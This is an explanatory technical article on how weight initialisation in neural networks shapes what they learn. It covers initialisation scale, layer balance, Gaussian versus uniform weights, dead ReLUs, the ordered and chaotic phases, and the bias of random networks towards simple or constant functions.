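In transformers, the scale of the initial weights can determine which of two kinds of solution is learned, even when both fit the training data equally well. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on combinations of simple operations and tested them on combinations that had not appeared in training. Transformers with small initial weights learned what each operation does and could combine them in new ways, while those with large initial weights memorised the answers for whole combinations.

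The scale of the initial weights can be described by a single exponent, γ, which sets the standard deviation of a layer's weights to 1/(fan-in)^γ. The usual schemes have γ = 0.5, apart from a constant factor. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, while γ = 0.8 gives 0.008. Most large language models use a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, which is equivalent to γ ≈ 0.65 at 400 inputs but 0.5 at 2,500. If γ alone determines whether a model learns rules or memorises, widening a model while keeping 0.02 shifts it towards memorising.

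Yao and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, found a related bias in language models trained on a mixture of tasks. Small initial weights favoured reasoning tasks, and large ones favoured tasks that require memory. They trace the difference to the early training of the embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and of the attention layers. Small initial weights are therefore not always better for transformers, because weights that help a model learn rules may slow its learning of facts, which it also needs to store.

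### Relative sizes of the layers

A single scale factor doesn't capture the balance between layers. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) extended the solvable model so that each coefficient is the difference of two products of the form u × v, with u in one layer and v in the next. The effective starting size then depends on u² + v² rather than on u × v.

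For example, if u = v = 0.1 at the start, the product uv is 0.01, and training on 2a + b = 2 ends at (0.95, 0.10), as in the table. If u = 1 and v = 0.01 instead, the product is still 0.01, but u² + v² is 50 times larger, and training ends at about (0.81, 0.38), close to the kernel solution. Shrinking one layer therefore does not get a network into the feature-learning regime if the other layer stays large.

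As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the balance between layers stops affecting what the network learns. Woodworth and colleagues showed this for ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units that learned a curve through a few points. With small initial weights, the networks joined the points with straight lines, whatever the balance between layers. With large initial weights, they learned smooth curves whose shape depended on that balance.

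The balance can matter again later, when a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this for the model with products. After pretraining, they reset the output layer to a size γ (unrelated to the exponent above) and trained on a second task. Each coefficient then has its own effective starting size:

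2c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

In this formula, β is the coefficient learned in pretraining and c is the sum of the squared initial weights. r ranges from −1, when all the initial weight is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the earlier layer.

With c = 0.01, r = 0 and γ = 0, an input that pretraining used, with β = 1, starts the second task at a size of 2.02, while an unused input starts at 0.04. Fine-tuning therefore changes the used input's coefficient much more readily, which favours reuse of what pretraining learned. But 2.02 is large enough that the network mostly reuses its features without refining them. If r is −0.99 instead, the sizes are 0.02 and 0.0004. Their ratio is still about 50, so fine-tuning still favours the inputs that pretraining used, but both sizes are small enough to allow further feature learning.

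Changing r from 0 to −0.99 does not affect the function learned in pretraining, because that function depends only on c. A difference in initialisation can therefore have no visible effect at the end of one training run but affect the next. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected fine-tuning in ResNets trained on photographs and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The best setting depended on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks had in common.

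### Where the common schemes fall

The experiments above mostly measure scale relative to the Kaiming scheme. For layers with equal fan-in and fan-out, the other schemes are easy to convert to this measure. The last two columns give the scale of the network's initial output relative to Kaiming's.

| Scheme | Size of each weight relative to Kaiming | Output scale, 2 layers | Output scale, 5 layers |
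|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Xavier | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| PyTorch's default | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Woodworth and colleagues found in their experiments that uniform Kaiming weights put a network at the edge of the kernel regime. Xavier and PyTorch's default give smaller weights, which puts them further towards feature learning. The differences are modest in shallow networks. On MNIST the test error stayed at about 1.4 percent for every scaling factor up to 2, which suggests that all three schemes would have done equally well there. Mehta and colleagues needed a standard deviation of 1 for some of their strongest effects, about 40 times what Kaiming gives a layer with 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

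The copying task is more sensitive to initialisation because one or a few images constrain the network so little. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared Kaiming and Xavier weights in a convolutional autoencoder. Before training, Kaiming weights gave a larger output. After training, the Kaiming networks returned noisier versions of the training images when given arbitrary inputs. The artefacts in *Identity Crisis* follow the same pattern in a different architecture, so it is less likely to be an accident of one set of experiments.

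Xavier also changes the balance between layers when fan-in and fan-out differ. In the MNIST network, which goes from 784 inputs to 5,000 hidden units, Xavier makes the hidden layer's weights 2.7 times smaller than Kaiming does, but the output layer's weights are almost the same size under both.

### Width and learning rate

Widening a network under any of these schemes moves it towards the kernel regime, because each weight then has to change less. Chizat and colleagues compared two ways of scaling a two-layer network with m hidden units. When they divided the output by √m, as the usual schemes in effect do, wider networks generalised poorly. When they divided it by m, the test error stayed near zero, because each unit's weights still had to change.

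Woodworth and colleagues found the boundary by training a model to fill in the missing entries of a 10×10 table with a simple hidden pattern. The model was a product of two matrices with an inner width of k, and it saw 60 of the 100 entries. When the initial weight variance times k was well below 1, training recovered the pattern. When it was well above 1, the model fitted the 60 entries and left the other 40 at their random initial values. Kaiming weights for a layer with k inputs have a variance of 2/k, so the variance times k is 2, near the boundary.

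*Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) describes how much training changes the input weights of very wide networks. As width grows, the relative change tends to zero, a finite value, or infinity, depending on how the initial weights shrink with width. If it tends to infinity, the active hidden units gather around a few directions, so a very wide network acts like a narrow one.

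The learning rate complicates comparisons between schemes, because the largest rate that works depends on the scale of the initial weights. In the solvable model with the input (2, 1), gradient descent on the squared error is stable only if the learning rate is below 1/K. This limit is 0.00025 if the weights start at 10, but about 0.06 near the end of training if they start at 0.1, some 250 times higher. A rate that suits one starting scale can make training diverge or barely progress at another. This could explain part of the gap between Kaiming and the other schemes in the copying experiments.

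## Does it matter whether weights are drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution?

The Gaussian and uniform versions of Xavier and Kaiming initialisation have the same weight variance, so any difference in what the network learns must come from the shape of the distribution. For most layers of a wide network, theory predicts almost no difference. The shape can matter for weights and biases that have few others to average out with, such as those in the first layer of a network with a single input.

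### Sums of many weights

A sum of many independent random numbers roughly follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each number is distributed. A hidden unit with many inputs therefore computes the same kind of sum whether its weights are uniform or Gaussian.

What remains of the difference shows up in the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for a uniform distribution, which has no extreme values. If a unit with uniform weights adds up n inputs of equal size, the kurtosis of the sum is:

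3 − 1.2/n

With one input this is 1.8, with two it is 2.4, and with 100 it is 2.988.

The gap is larger if a few large inputs dominate the sum. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives a formula for this case. ReLU outputs are an example, because half of them are zero. If the inputs are Gaussian values passed through a ReLU, the gap is 7.2/n instead of 1.2/n, so with 100 inputs the kurtosis is 2.93.

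The effect of the distribution's shape on an untrained network therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/width, as the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also concludes. Other effects of finite width are of the same order. Caesar calculated that, to keep two similar inputs equally far apart, a tanh network needs a weight variance larger than an infinitely wide one does by about 8/width, or roughly 0.12 at a width of 64. Uniform weights would add another term proportional to 1/width, which is zero in a linear network and which Caesar did not evaluate for tanh.

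Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that deep networks with independent weights approach the same Gaussian limit as they widen, whatever the weight distribution, as long as it has no heavy tails. The rate they can guarantee is very slow. With two hidden layers, making the network a million times wider shrinks their bound on the distance from that limit by only about a third. They think the best possible rate is probably one over the square root of the width, which would shrink the bound a thousandfold for the same increase in width.

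Measurements agree with the theory even when every weight is either +1 or −1, a distribution with the lowest possible kurtosis, 1. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) tested how several average properties of such networks change with width, including one that governs how fast the kernel K begins to change during training. Theory predicts that this property shrinks like 1/width, an exponent of −1. The measured exponents were −1.02 for linear networks, −1.01 for ReLU and −0.97 for tanh.

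A comparison of Gaussian and uniform weights is fair only if their variances match. An exercise in *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, compares Gaussian weights with variance g²/N to uniform weights between −g/√N and g/√N. When the networks are wide, both have Gaussian outputs at initialisation, but the uniform weights have a third of the variance, so the network that uses them has outputs about 1.7 times smaller.

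The averaging argument does not cover every parameter. *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (Golikov and Yang, 2022) showed that in wide networks the shape of the distribution matters only for some groups of parameters. It matters for bias terms, for example, because each unit has only one, so there is nothing to average it with. Balasubramanian and Ross note that the bias terms must themselves be Gaussian for the limit to be Gaussian.

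### Curves through a few points

A network with one input has the same problem in its first layer, because each hidden unit there has only one weight. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, by Hui Jin and Guido Montúfar, describes exactly how the initial distribution affects the trained function in this case.

Their network has one input, one wide layer of ReLU units and one output. A hidden unit with weight w and bias b has a kink at x = −b/w, where the ReLU switches on or off. The network's output is made of straight segments that meet only at these kinks, and the initial distribution determines where the kinks are.

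When the hidden layer is very wide, nearly all the learning happens in the output weights and the kinks barely move, as in the kernel regime. Gradient descent then fits the data with the smallest total squared change in the output weights. Suppose the curve has to change its slope by 1 at some point. If ten units with input weights of size 1 have kinks there, each output weight changes by 0.1, and the squared changes add up to 0.1. With a hundred such units, each output weight changes by 0.01, and the squared changes add up to 0.01.

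Bending the curve is therefore cheap where there are many kinks, and also where the units with those kinks have large input weights. The penalty on squared curvature at x is:

1 / (density of kinks at x × mean squared input weight of the units with kinks at x)

Jin and Montúfar proved that, of all the changes to the network's initial function that would make it fit the data, training makes the one with the least squared curvature, weighted by this penalty.

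If the weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1, the penalty on bending is proportional to (1 + x²)². At x = 2, the density of kinks and the mean squared weight are each a fifth of their values at 0, so the penalty is 25 times as large.

If weights and biases are drawn uniformly, the penalty is the same everywhere between −R and R, where R is the range of the biases divided by the range of the weights. This is because a unit with weight w has its kink at x if its bias is −wx, and every bias within the range is equally likely. If all the data lie within that interval, training adds a natural cubic spline, the curve through the points with the smallest total squared second derivative.

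Jin and Montúfar plot the curves learned from three initialisations. One has uniform weights between −1 and 1 and uniform biases between −2 and 2. The other two have Gaussian weights with variance 1, and Gaussian biases with variance 1 or 0.1. All three curves pass through the same points but differ between those points. The curves from the Gaussian initialisations tend to bend near zero, where the Gaussian penalty on bending is low, and to be straighter further out.

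These three starts differ in the shape of the distribution, but the biases are also spread more widely relative to the weights in the uniform case. We can separate the two effects by solving the same minimisation problem for the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), assuming that the network's initial output is zero. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of the biases divided by that of the weights.

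| Relative spread of biases | Distribution | Penalty at x = 2 relative to x = 0 | Curve at x = 0.5 | Curve at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | 25 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Uniform | 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 2 | Gaussian | 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Uniform | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | Gaussian | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 10 | Uniform | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Switching from Gaussian to uniform at the same relative spread changes the curve by at most 0.11. Widening the Gaussian biases from 1 to 10 changes it by up to 0.17 and makes the curves from the two distributions almost indistinguishable. PyTorch's default draws weights and biases from the same range, so with one input it matches the second row and does not give a natural cubic spline over these points.

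The theorem holds for full-batch gradient descent on the squared error, with small steps and a sufficiently wide layer. The gap between the trained network and the predicted curve shrinks like one over the square root of the width. In tests with Gaussian initialisation and 20 to 1,280 hidden units, the trained networks approached the predicted curve as the width grew. The proof first subtracts a suitable straight line from the data, a small adjustment because straight lines have no curvature.

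With more inputs, each unit's kink becomes a line or plane across the input space, and Gaussian initialisation favours kinks near the origin even more strongly. For d inputs and unit variances, the penalty for bending at distance c from the origin is proportional to (1 + c²)^((d + 3)/2). At a distance of 1, the penalty is 4 times as large as at the origin with one input, and about 90 times as large with ten. Jin and Montúfar obtain an even penalty with multiple inputs by using uniform biases and weight vectors of equal length that point in uniformly random directions. Drawing each weight separately from a uniform distribution does not produce such vectors.

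### When every kink starts at zero

The original Kaiming scheme, Keras and Flax all start the biases at zero. In a network with one input, every kink then starts at x = 0, whatever the distribution of the weights. The untrained network's output is a straight line on each side of zero, and the network can learn a curved function only if training moves some of the kinks.

Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, found that training often fails because of how the network is initialised. About half of the units start with a negative weight, so when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, they return zero for every training example and receive no gradient. The other half are linear over that range. Steinwart trained networks of different widths on a target with kinks at 1/3 and 1/2. Two hidden units could represent this target exactly, but the networks had not learned it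 after 250 passes through the data.

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) proved in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that, for a class of data sets, gradient descent is very likely to leave the kinks close to zero. The network then fits only a straight line to the data on each side of zero.

This happens because the output weights learn much faster than the input weights. With m hidden units, the output weights start at a size of about 1/√m and the input weights at about 1. The gradient for an output weight grows with the input weight of the same unit, and vice versa. Changing the output weights tilts the two straight lines. If the best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin, tilting is enough to reach it. The remaining errors on each side then average to zero and are uncorrelated with the input, so every gradient is zero and training stops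 before the kinks have moved far.

In the proof, each bias changes by at most about m^(−3/2). The smallest of the m input weights is typically about 1/m, so no kink moves more than about 1/√m.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The inputs stay some distance away from zero.
- Each side has at least two different inputs.
- The best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin or very close to it.
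- The learning rate is at most a constant divided by m.

The probability that the network escapes shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m as the width m grows, so wider networks are more likely to fail. This holds for any symmetric weight distribution with a bounded density and finite moments. Both Gaussian and uniform Kaiming initialisation meet these conditions, so switching between them doesn't help.

Holzmüller and Steinwart give an example with six points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). The best line on each side of x = 0 is y = 0, which has a mean squared error of 2. A network with six hidden units could fit all the points exactly, but a wide network whose biases start at zero is very likely to end up close to y = 0. For suitable data distributions, the error also stays above the best possible level as the data set and the network both grow, provided the network grows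 more slowly than the data set.

To test the theory, they ran 10,000 simulations for each network width m, sampling the training data from these six points. The probability that a kink ever reached a data point fell roughly as 1/√m, both for full gradient descent and for SGD with batches of 16. Stopping training early lowered the probability further. When they shifted all the targets upwards, which violates the third condition, the probability stayed low for small shifts and narrow networks but followed a different pattern in wider ones.

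Another experiment used two inputs, with 33 data points on three rings around the origin. The target was −2 on the middle ring and 1 on the other two. Kinks reached data points more often than with one input, but less often in wider networks. Even when a kink reached a data point, the error often stayed no lower than that of the best fit that is straight along each ray from the origin.

Steinwart proposes placing the kinks among the data by drawing a position for each unit at random from the range of the inputs, drawing the weight as usual, and setting the bias to minus the weight times the position. On a simple straight-line target, networks initialised this way fitted well after 10 passes through the data, while those with standard Kaiming initialisation still fitted poorly after 50.

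Small random biases don't have the same effect, because they place few kinks between 0.5 and 1. If the biases are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of √2, then by Steinwart's formulas only 2.2 percent of the kinks fall in that range. With uniform weights and biases of the same standard deviations, 1.8 percent do. In a network of 128 units, that is two or three kinks in either case.

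Jin and Montúfar show that a suitable choice of kink positions can produce any curvature penalty, which suggests that one could penalise bending less wherever the data seem to need it. Holzmüller and Steinwart are more cautious. A wide enough network with random kinks may be able to fit its data without moving them, but they say it is unclear whether such a network also does well on new data.

### Direct comparisons in deep networks

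In a deep network whose units have many inputs, most weights are averaged with many others, and direct comparisons have mostly found little or no difference between the two distributions. *How to Start Training* (2018) tested fully connected ReLU networks whose width equalled their depth. Gaussian and uniform Kaiming initialisation both kept the mean squared signal steady as depth increased.

The same tests included a truncated Gaussian, which some frameworks use, with values beyond two standard deviations cut off. This leaves 77 percent of the variance. If a program does not widen the distribution to compensate, 20 layers reduce the mean squared signal to about 0.6 percent of its original value. Someone comparing a truncated Gaussian with a uniform distribution could easily mistake this loss for an effect of the distribution's shape.

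*Frivolous Units* (2019) examined how many hidden units become redundant as AlexNets, a type of convolutional image classifier, are made wider. In the trained networks, the uniform versions of Xavier and Kaiming initialisation gave very similar results to the Gaussian versions. This is only indirect evidence about the functions the networks learn, because two networks with equally many redundant units could still give different answers to unfamiliar inputs. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs in the one-image experiments, and they describe no difference between the Gaussian and uniform versions of either scheme.

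The shape of the distribution has a clearer effect when training cannot adjust the size of the weights. *Signing the Supermask* (2022) keeps the initial weights fixed and learns only whether to keep each one, remove it or flip its sign. Weights of equal size with random signs gave higher accuracy than uniform Kaiming weights in every convolutional network tested, and the uniform weights gave much more variable results. In ordinary training, gradient descent can enlarge a weight that starts too small, but a mask cannot.

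## Why do deep networks drift towards a constant function?

In the one-image experiments, the deepest convolutional networks returned the training digit whatever the input was. This is partly because each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. Even before training, the upper layers of a deep network therefore receive nearly the same values for every image, and training then tends to produce the same output for every image.

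### How ReLU layers make inputs alike

We can compare two inputs by multiplying their matching values, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the inputs' lengths. The result, c, is 1 if the inputs point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a wide random layer without bias terms, the weighted sums for two inputs have about the same c as the inputs themselves, so nearly all of the change in c comes from the ReLU.

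If c is 0, the sums that a hidden unit computes for the two inputs are independent. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the product of the unit's two outputs is never negative. If the sums follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the product averages 1/(2π), or about 0.16, and each output has a mean square of 0.5. The value of c after the ReLU is the ratio of these two numbers, 1/π, or about 0.32.

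For any starting value, the new correlation is:

c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π

Here arccos c is the angle between the two inputs in radians. The rule is a special case of a formula that Poole, Lahiri and colleagues derived in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) for networks with any nonlinear function.

Over the first four layers, c rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. It reaches 0.87 after ten layers and 0.95 after twenty, and keeps rising towards 1.

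The size of the weights doesn't appear in this formula because doubling every weight in a layer doubles the sums for both inputs and leaves the angle between them unchanged. Without bias terms, the drift is therefore the same under the Xavier and Kaiming schemes, with any gain.

Two vectors of equal length with a correlation of 0.95 still differ by about a third of that length, so the ReLU alone would not erase the input after twenty layers. In convolutional networks, random filters also blur the image by mixing neighbouring pixels, an effect the formula leaves out.

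### What the bias terms add

A bias term adds the same number whatever the input is. If the input's contribution to the signal shrinks from layer to layer, the bias terms' contribution eventually outweighs it. The variance of the weights determines how soon this happens.

In a stack of the 5×5 convolutions used in *Identity Crisis*, each layer has a fan-in of 3,200, so PyTorch's default initialisation draws the bias terms with a variance of 1/9,600. This example assumes the input has a mean square of 1.

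| Scheme for the weights | The input's squared signal per layer | Squared signal from the bias terms | Depth at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default | Shrinks 6-fold | Settles at 1/8,000 | About 5 layers |
| Xavier | Shrinks 2-fold | Settles at 1/4,800 | About 12 layers |
| Kaiming | Stays the same | Grows by 1/9,600 per layer | 9,600 layers, so in practice never |

Under PyTorch's default, the input accounts for only about one part in 7,500 of the squared signal after ten layers.

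The first layer of the real networks changes these figures. Its fan-in is only 25, so its bias terms have a variance of 1/75, or about 0.013. The Xavier scheme gives this layer such small weights that the weighted sums have a mean square of about 0.016, barely above that variance. If we carry both parts through the later layers, the contribution from the bias terms exceeds that from the input at the fifth layer under Xavier and at the sixth under PyTorch's default. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that deep Xavier networks leaned towards the constant function much like the default ones.

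Beyond that depth, the two schemes diverge again. At the tenth layer, the input supplies about 11 percent of the squared signal under Xavier and about 0.03 percent under PyTorch's default.

The calculation agrees well with Zhang and colleagues' results from an untrained 20-layer network, whose layers stopped being useful for telling digits apart after the first five or six. It does not predict the depth at which trained networks fail. Trained seven-layer networks still approximately copied their input, and the constant function appeared only from about 15 layers, so training can evidently amplify a faint trace of the input.

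The calculation also suggests widening the network should hardly help. With 1,024 channels instead of 128, the bias terms have an eighth of the variance, which moves the crossing point under PyTorch's default from about five layers to about six. Zhang and colleagues found that 20-layer networks with far more channels still learned the constant function.

The table assumes that the networks had bias terms and that the researchers changed only the weights, leaving PyTorch's random bias terms in place for every scheme. Both assumptions could be wrong. If the bias terms started at zero, as in the original Kaiming scheme, the input signal would never become smaller than them. It is also unclear whether the networks had bias terms, because the paper's discussion mentions them but its parameter counts match the weights alone. Without bias terms, the schemes would differ only in how far they shrink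 the signal, and the drift in c would be the same for all of them.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

Poole and colleagues studied the same question for wide networks in general. They measure how the squared difference between two nearly identical inputs changes from one layer to the next. The factor, which they call χ₁, is:

χ₁ = fan-in × weight variance × mean squared slope of the nonlinear function

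Nearby inputs converge when χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate when it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The boundary, where χ₁ = 1, is often called the edge of chaos.

The mean squared slope is ½ for a ReLU, while for tanh it depends on how large the inputs are. The table shows χ₁ for layers with equal fan-in and fan-out, and the tanh values assume zero biases.

| Scheme | ReLU | tanh |
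|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default | 1/6, ordered | 1/3, ordered |
| Xavier | 1/2, ordered | 1, at the edge |
| Kaiming | 1, at the edge | About 1.1, chaotic |

Each scheme therefore sits at the edge for the type of unit it was designed for. With larger weights than Kaiming's, the values in a ReLU network grow without limit, but two inputs still become more alike in direction, because scaling up a ReLU's input only scales up its output. In a tanh network, larger weights push the units' outputs close to 1 or −1, and a small difference between inputs can flip a unit from one end to the other.

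Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the ordered phase, the circle shrank towards a single point. In the chaotic phase, it became more and more tangled, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth. Both effects built up gradually. The typical size of the values settled within about four layers, but the correlations between inputs took about twenty.

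Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ₁ into a depth limit. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a characteristic number of layers:

depth scale = −1 / ln χ₁

For ReLU networks this gives a depth scale of 0.56 layers under PyTorch's default, 1.4 under Xavier, and no limit under Kaiming. Gradients are multiplied by the same factor at each layer on the way back, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that networks train when their depth is not much larger than this scale. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removes the edge between the two phases. Two copies of the same input then lose different units and drift apart, so depth is always limited.

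*Opening the Black Box* (2024) still starts from the observation that deeper networks must begin closer to the edge of chaos to be trainable. But this depth limit is only a rough guide for the copying task. If *Identity Crisis* used PyTorch's default initialisation, a ten-layer network was almost twenty times deeper than its depth scale, yet networks of up to ten layers learned to copy. Two million training steps on one image give plenty of time to amplify a weak signal.

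### Why training gives every input the same answer

An untrained network that ignores its input returns a random constant, which training must turn into the training image. When training corrects the output at its one example X, the output at another input x moves K(x, X)/K(X, X) times as much, where K is the kernel from the earlier discussion of wide networks. Deep in the ordered phase, this ratio approaches 1, because the last few layers supply most of the gradient and receive the same values for every input. The initial outputs at x and X are also nearly equal, so the trained network returns the training image for any x, which is the constant function.

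In the chaotic phase, the ratio approaches 0. Training then changes the output only at the training example, and the network keeps its random initial function everywhere else.

At the edge, the result lies between the two. In a wide, fully connected ReLU network with Kaiming weights and no bias terms, the ratio for perpendicular inputs is about 0.32 at ten layers and falls slowly towards ¼ as depth increases. Such a network would return roughly a third of the training image mixed with its own random output. That fits the hard-to-interpret outputs of the deep Kaiming networks, although those were convolutional and may have left the kernel regime.

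With several training examples, the same effect slows training. Suppose two training images have a ratio of 0.99. Gradient descent reduces the error they have in common 199 times faster than the error that distinguishes them, because the two rates are proportional to 1 + 0.99 and 1 − 0.99. A deep network in the ordered phase therefore learns the average target quickly and takes far longer to tell its inputs apart. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) shows that the kernel of a very deep, wide network depends only weakly on the data. It also identifies large ranges of weight and bias variances for which networks can memorise their training set but fail completely on new inputs.

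Networks without ReLUs can also drift. The linear networks of Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the constant function, though they needed more layers. A wide random linear layer preserves the angle between inputs on average, so a different mechanism probably explains their drift. Under PyTorch's default initialisation, each linear layer keeps a third of the squared signal, so after six layers only about 1/700 of the initial function's squared signal is left to appear as noise. The rest of the output is what training added, which comes from the training image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues similarly found that linear networks with small initial weights mostly return combinations of their training images.

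Vanishing gradients don't fully explain the drift either. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights of the lowest five layers hardly moved during training in a fully connected ReLU network with 11 hidden layers. But networks of this type began to favour the constant function at three hidden layers, where every layer still trained.

### Networks that are dead at the start

A narrow ReLU network can lose all information about its input. A hidden layer outputs only zeros if every unit's weighted sum is negative. Without bias terms, each sum is negative with probability ½, so a layer of n units outputs only zeros for a given input with probability 1/2ⁿ. All later layers then output zeros too.

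With two units per layer, each layer lets the input through with probability ¾, so it gets through ten hidden layers with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. With ten units per layer and twenty layers, the probability is 98 percent. With 128 units per layer, the chance that the input is blocked is too small to observe in practice.

A network that returns zeros for every training input can't recover by gradient descent. Its hidden units are all inactive or receive only zeros, so they get no gradient. Only the output biases can still change, so the network can learn only a constant. With the squared loss, the best constant is the average of the training targets. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu et al., 2019) proves that a ReLU network of fixed width is almost certain to start out dead in this way if it is deep enough, and proposes drawing the weights and biases from an asymmetric distribution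 to make this less likely.

In *Identity Crisis*, dead units may have contributed to the failure of the three-channel networks to train beyond eight layers, but they cannot explain the constant function in the 128-channel networks.

Training can also make units inactive. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana et al., 2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise and a weight decay reduced towards zero. After a very long time, the noise spreads the weights over all the settings that give a low loss, so a function becomes more likely if more settings produce it. For ReLU networks, settings with inactive units are so numerous that, for a broad class of losses, the network ends up returning zero, which the paper calls "heat death".

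This result concerns the long-run effect of noise and does not depend on the initial weights. Portilheiro and colleagues proved that training without weight decay reaches the same limit, but only for a much simpler linear model with plain random noise, which lacks the structure of SGD noise. The one-image experiments had no such noise.

### Which functions random networks compute

The drift towards a constant function is the extreme case of a wider bias towards simple functions. The prior over functions is the probability that a network computes each function when its weights are drawn at random, before training.

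For example, a single unit might receive two inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If both weights are negative, it returns 0 for all four input patterns. If both are positive, it returns 1 for three of them, and if the signs differ, it returns 1 for one or two. When the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, these four counts are equally likely, so the unit returns 0 everywhere with a probability of ¼. The probability would be only 1/16 for a function picked at random from the 16 possible ones.

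*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves this bias for a single unit with any number of inputs. Low entropy means that the outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. With seven inputs, a randomly initialised unit returns 0 for every input with probability 1/128, compared with 1/2¹²⁸ for a function picked at random. Gaussian and uniform weights gave nearly the same results, and adding a hidden layer strengthened the bias.

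In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random ReLU networks favour functions with short descriptions, and that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. The result hardly depended on how they drew the weights, so it was difficult to test whether this preference is what helps networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, got around this by using tanh networks, which larger weights push into the chaotic phase.

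The experiment used networks with ten layers of 40 units and seven inputs, each 0 or 1, so each network's function assigns labels to 128 input patterns. It sampled 100 million sets of weights and measured the complexity of each resulting function by how much its list of labels could be compressed. The preference for simple functions was about as strong as in ReLU networks at a weight scale of 1, where the variance is 1/fan-in, and weaker at a weight scale of 8.

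Even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the complex functions were together still more likely than the simple ones. At a scale of 1, the bias towards simple functions almost exactly cancels this growth, so simple and complex functions turn up about equally often.

The difference carried over to trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from both starting scales on half of the 128 patterns until they made no errors, then tested them on the other half. On simple targets, the networks that started at scale 1 made far fewer test errors. They typically found functions simpler than the target, while those that started at scale 8 found more complex ones. Neither group did well on very complex targets. This is direct evidence that an initialisation scheme's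 prior can affect which function training finds, at least in a small network without weight decay or much data.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) relates the prior to the number of random draws needed to find a network that fits the training set. If random weights fit the set with probability p, this takes about 1/p draws. A simple target has a large share of the prior, so it needs few draws, while a complex target could need astronomically many.

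### From simple functions to constant ones

Adding layers can make the preference for simplicity too strong. Fink (2026, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*) calculated this effect exactly for a model without weights. Each node in a layer computes a random yes-or-no function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two nodes per layer, there are 16 possible functions of the two inputs, and two of them are constant (always yes and always no).

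With no extra layers, the constant functions have a combined probability of 12.5 percent. One extra layer raises it to 33 percent, two to 50 percent and three to 62 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as depth grows. The probability rises because once every node in some layer is constant, the output is constant whatever the other layers do.

Before constant functions take over, adding depth biases the remaining functions more strongly towards simple ones, which is useful. Fink found that constants take over at a depth of roughly 2 to the power of the number of inputs, or about 128 layers for seven inputs, and little else remains beyond that depth. The model has no weights or ReLUs, so this number does not apply directly to ordinary networks.

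In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) proved that infinitely deep ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and a yes-or-no output compute only constant functions, as the rise of c towards 1 suggests. When they replaced the ReLU with a sign function, which returns only 1 or −1, and included a constant among the inputs, an infinitely deep network was equally likely to compute any function.

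So not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) found that random networks are biased towards a level of complexity that depends on the architecture and need not be low. ReLUs and other popular components make it low, which often matches the functions that people want networks to learn. The fine ripples in untrained deep sine networks are an example of high complexity.

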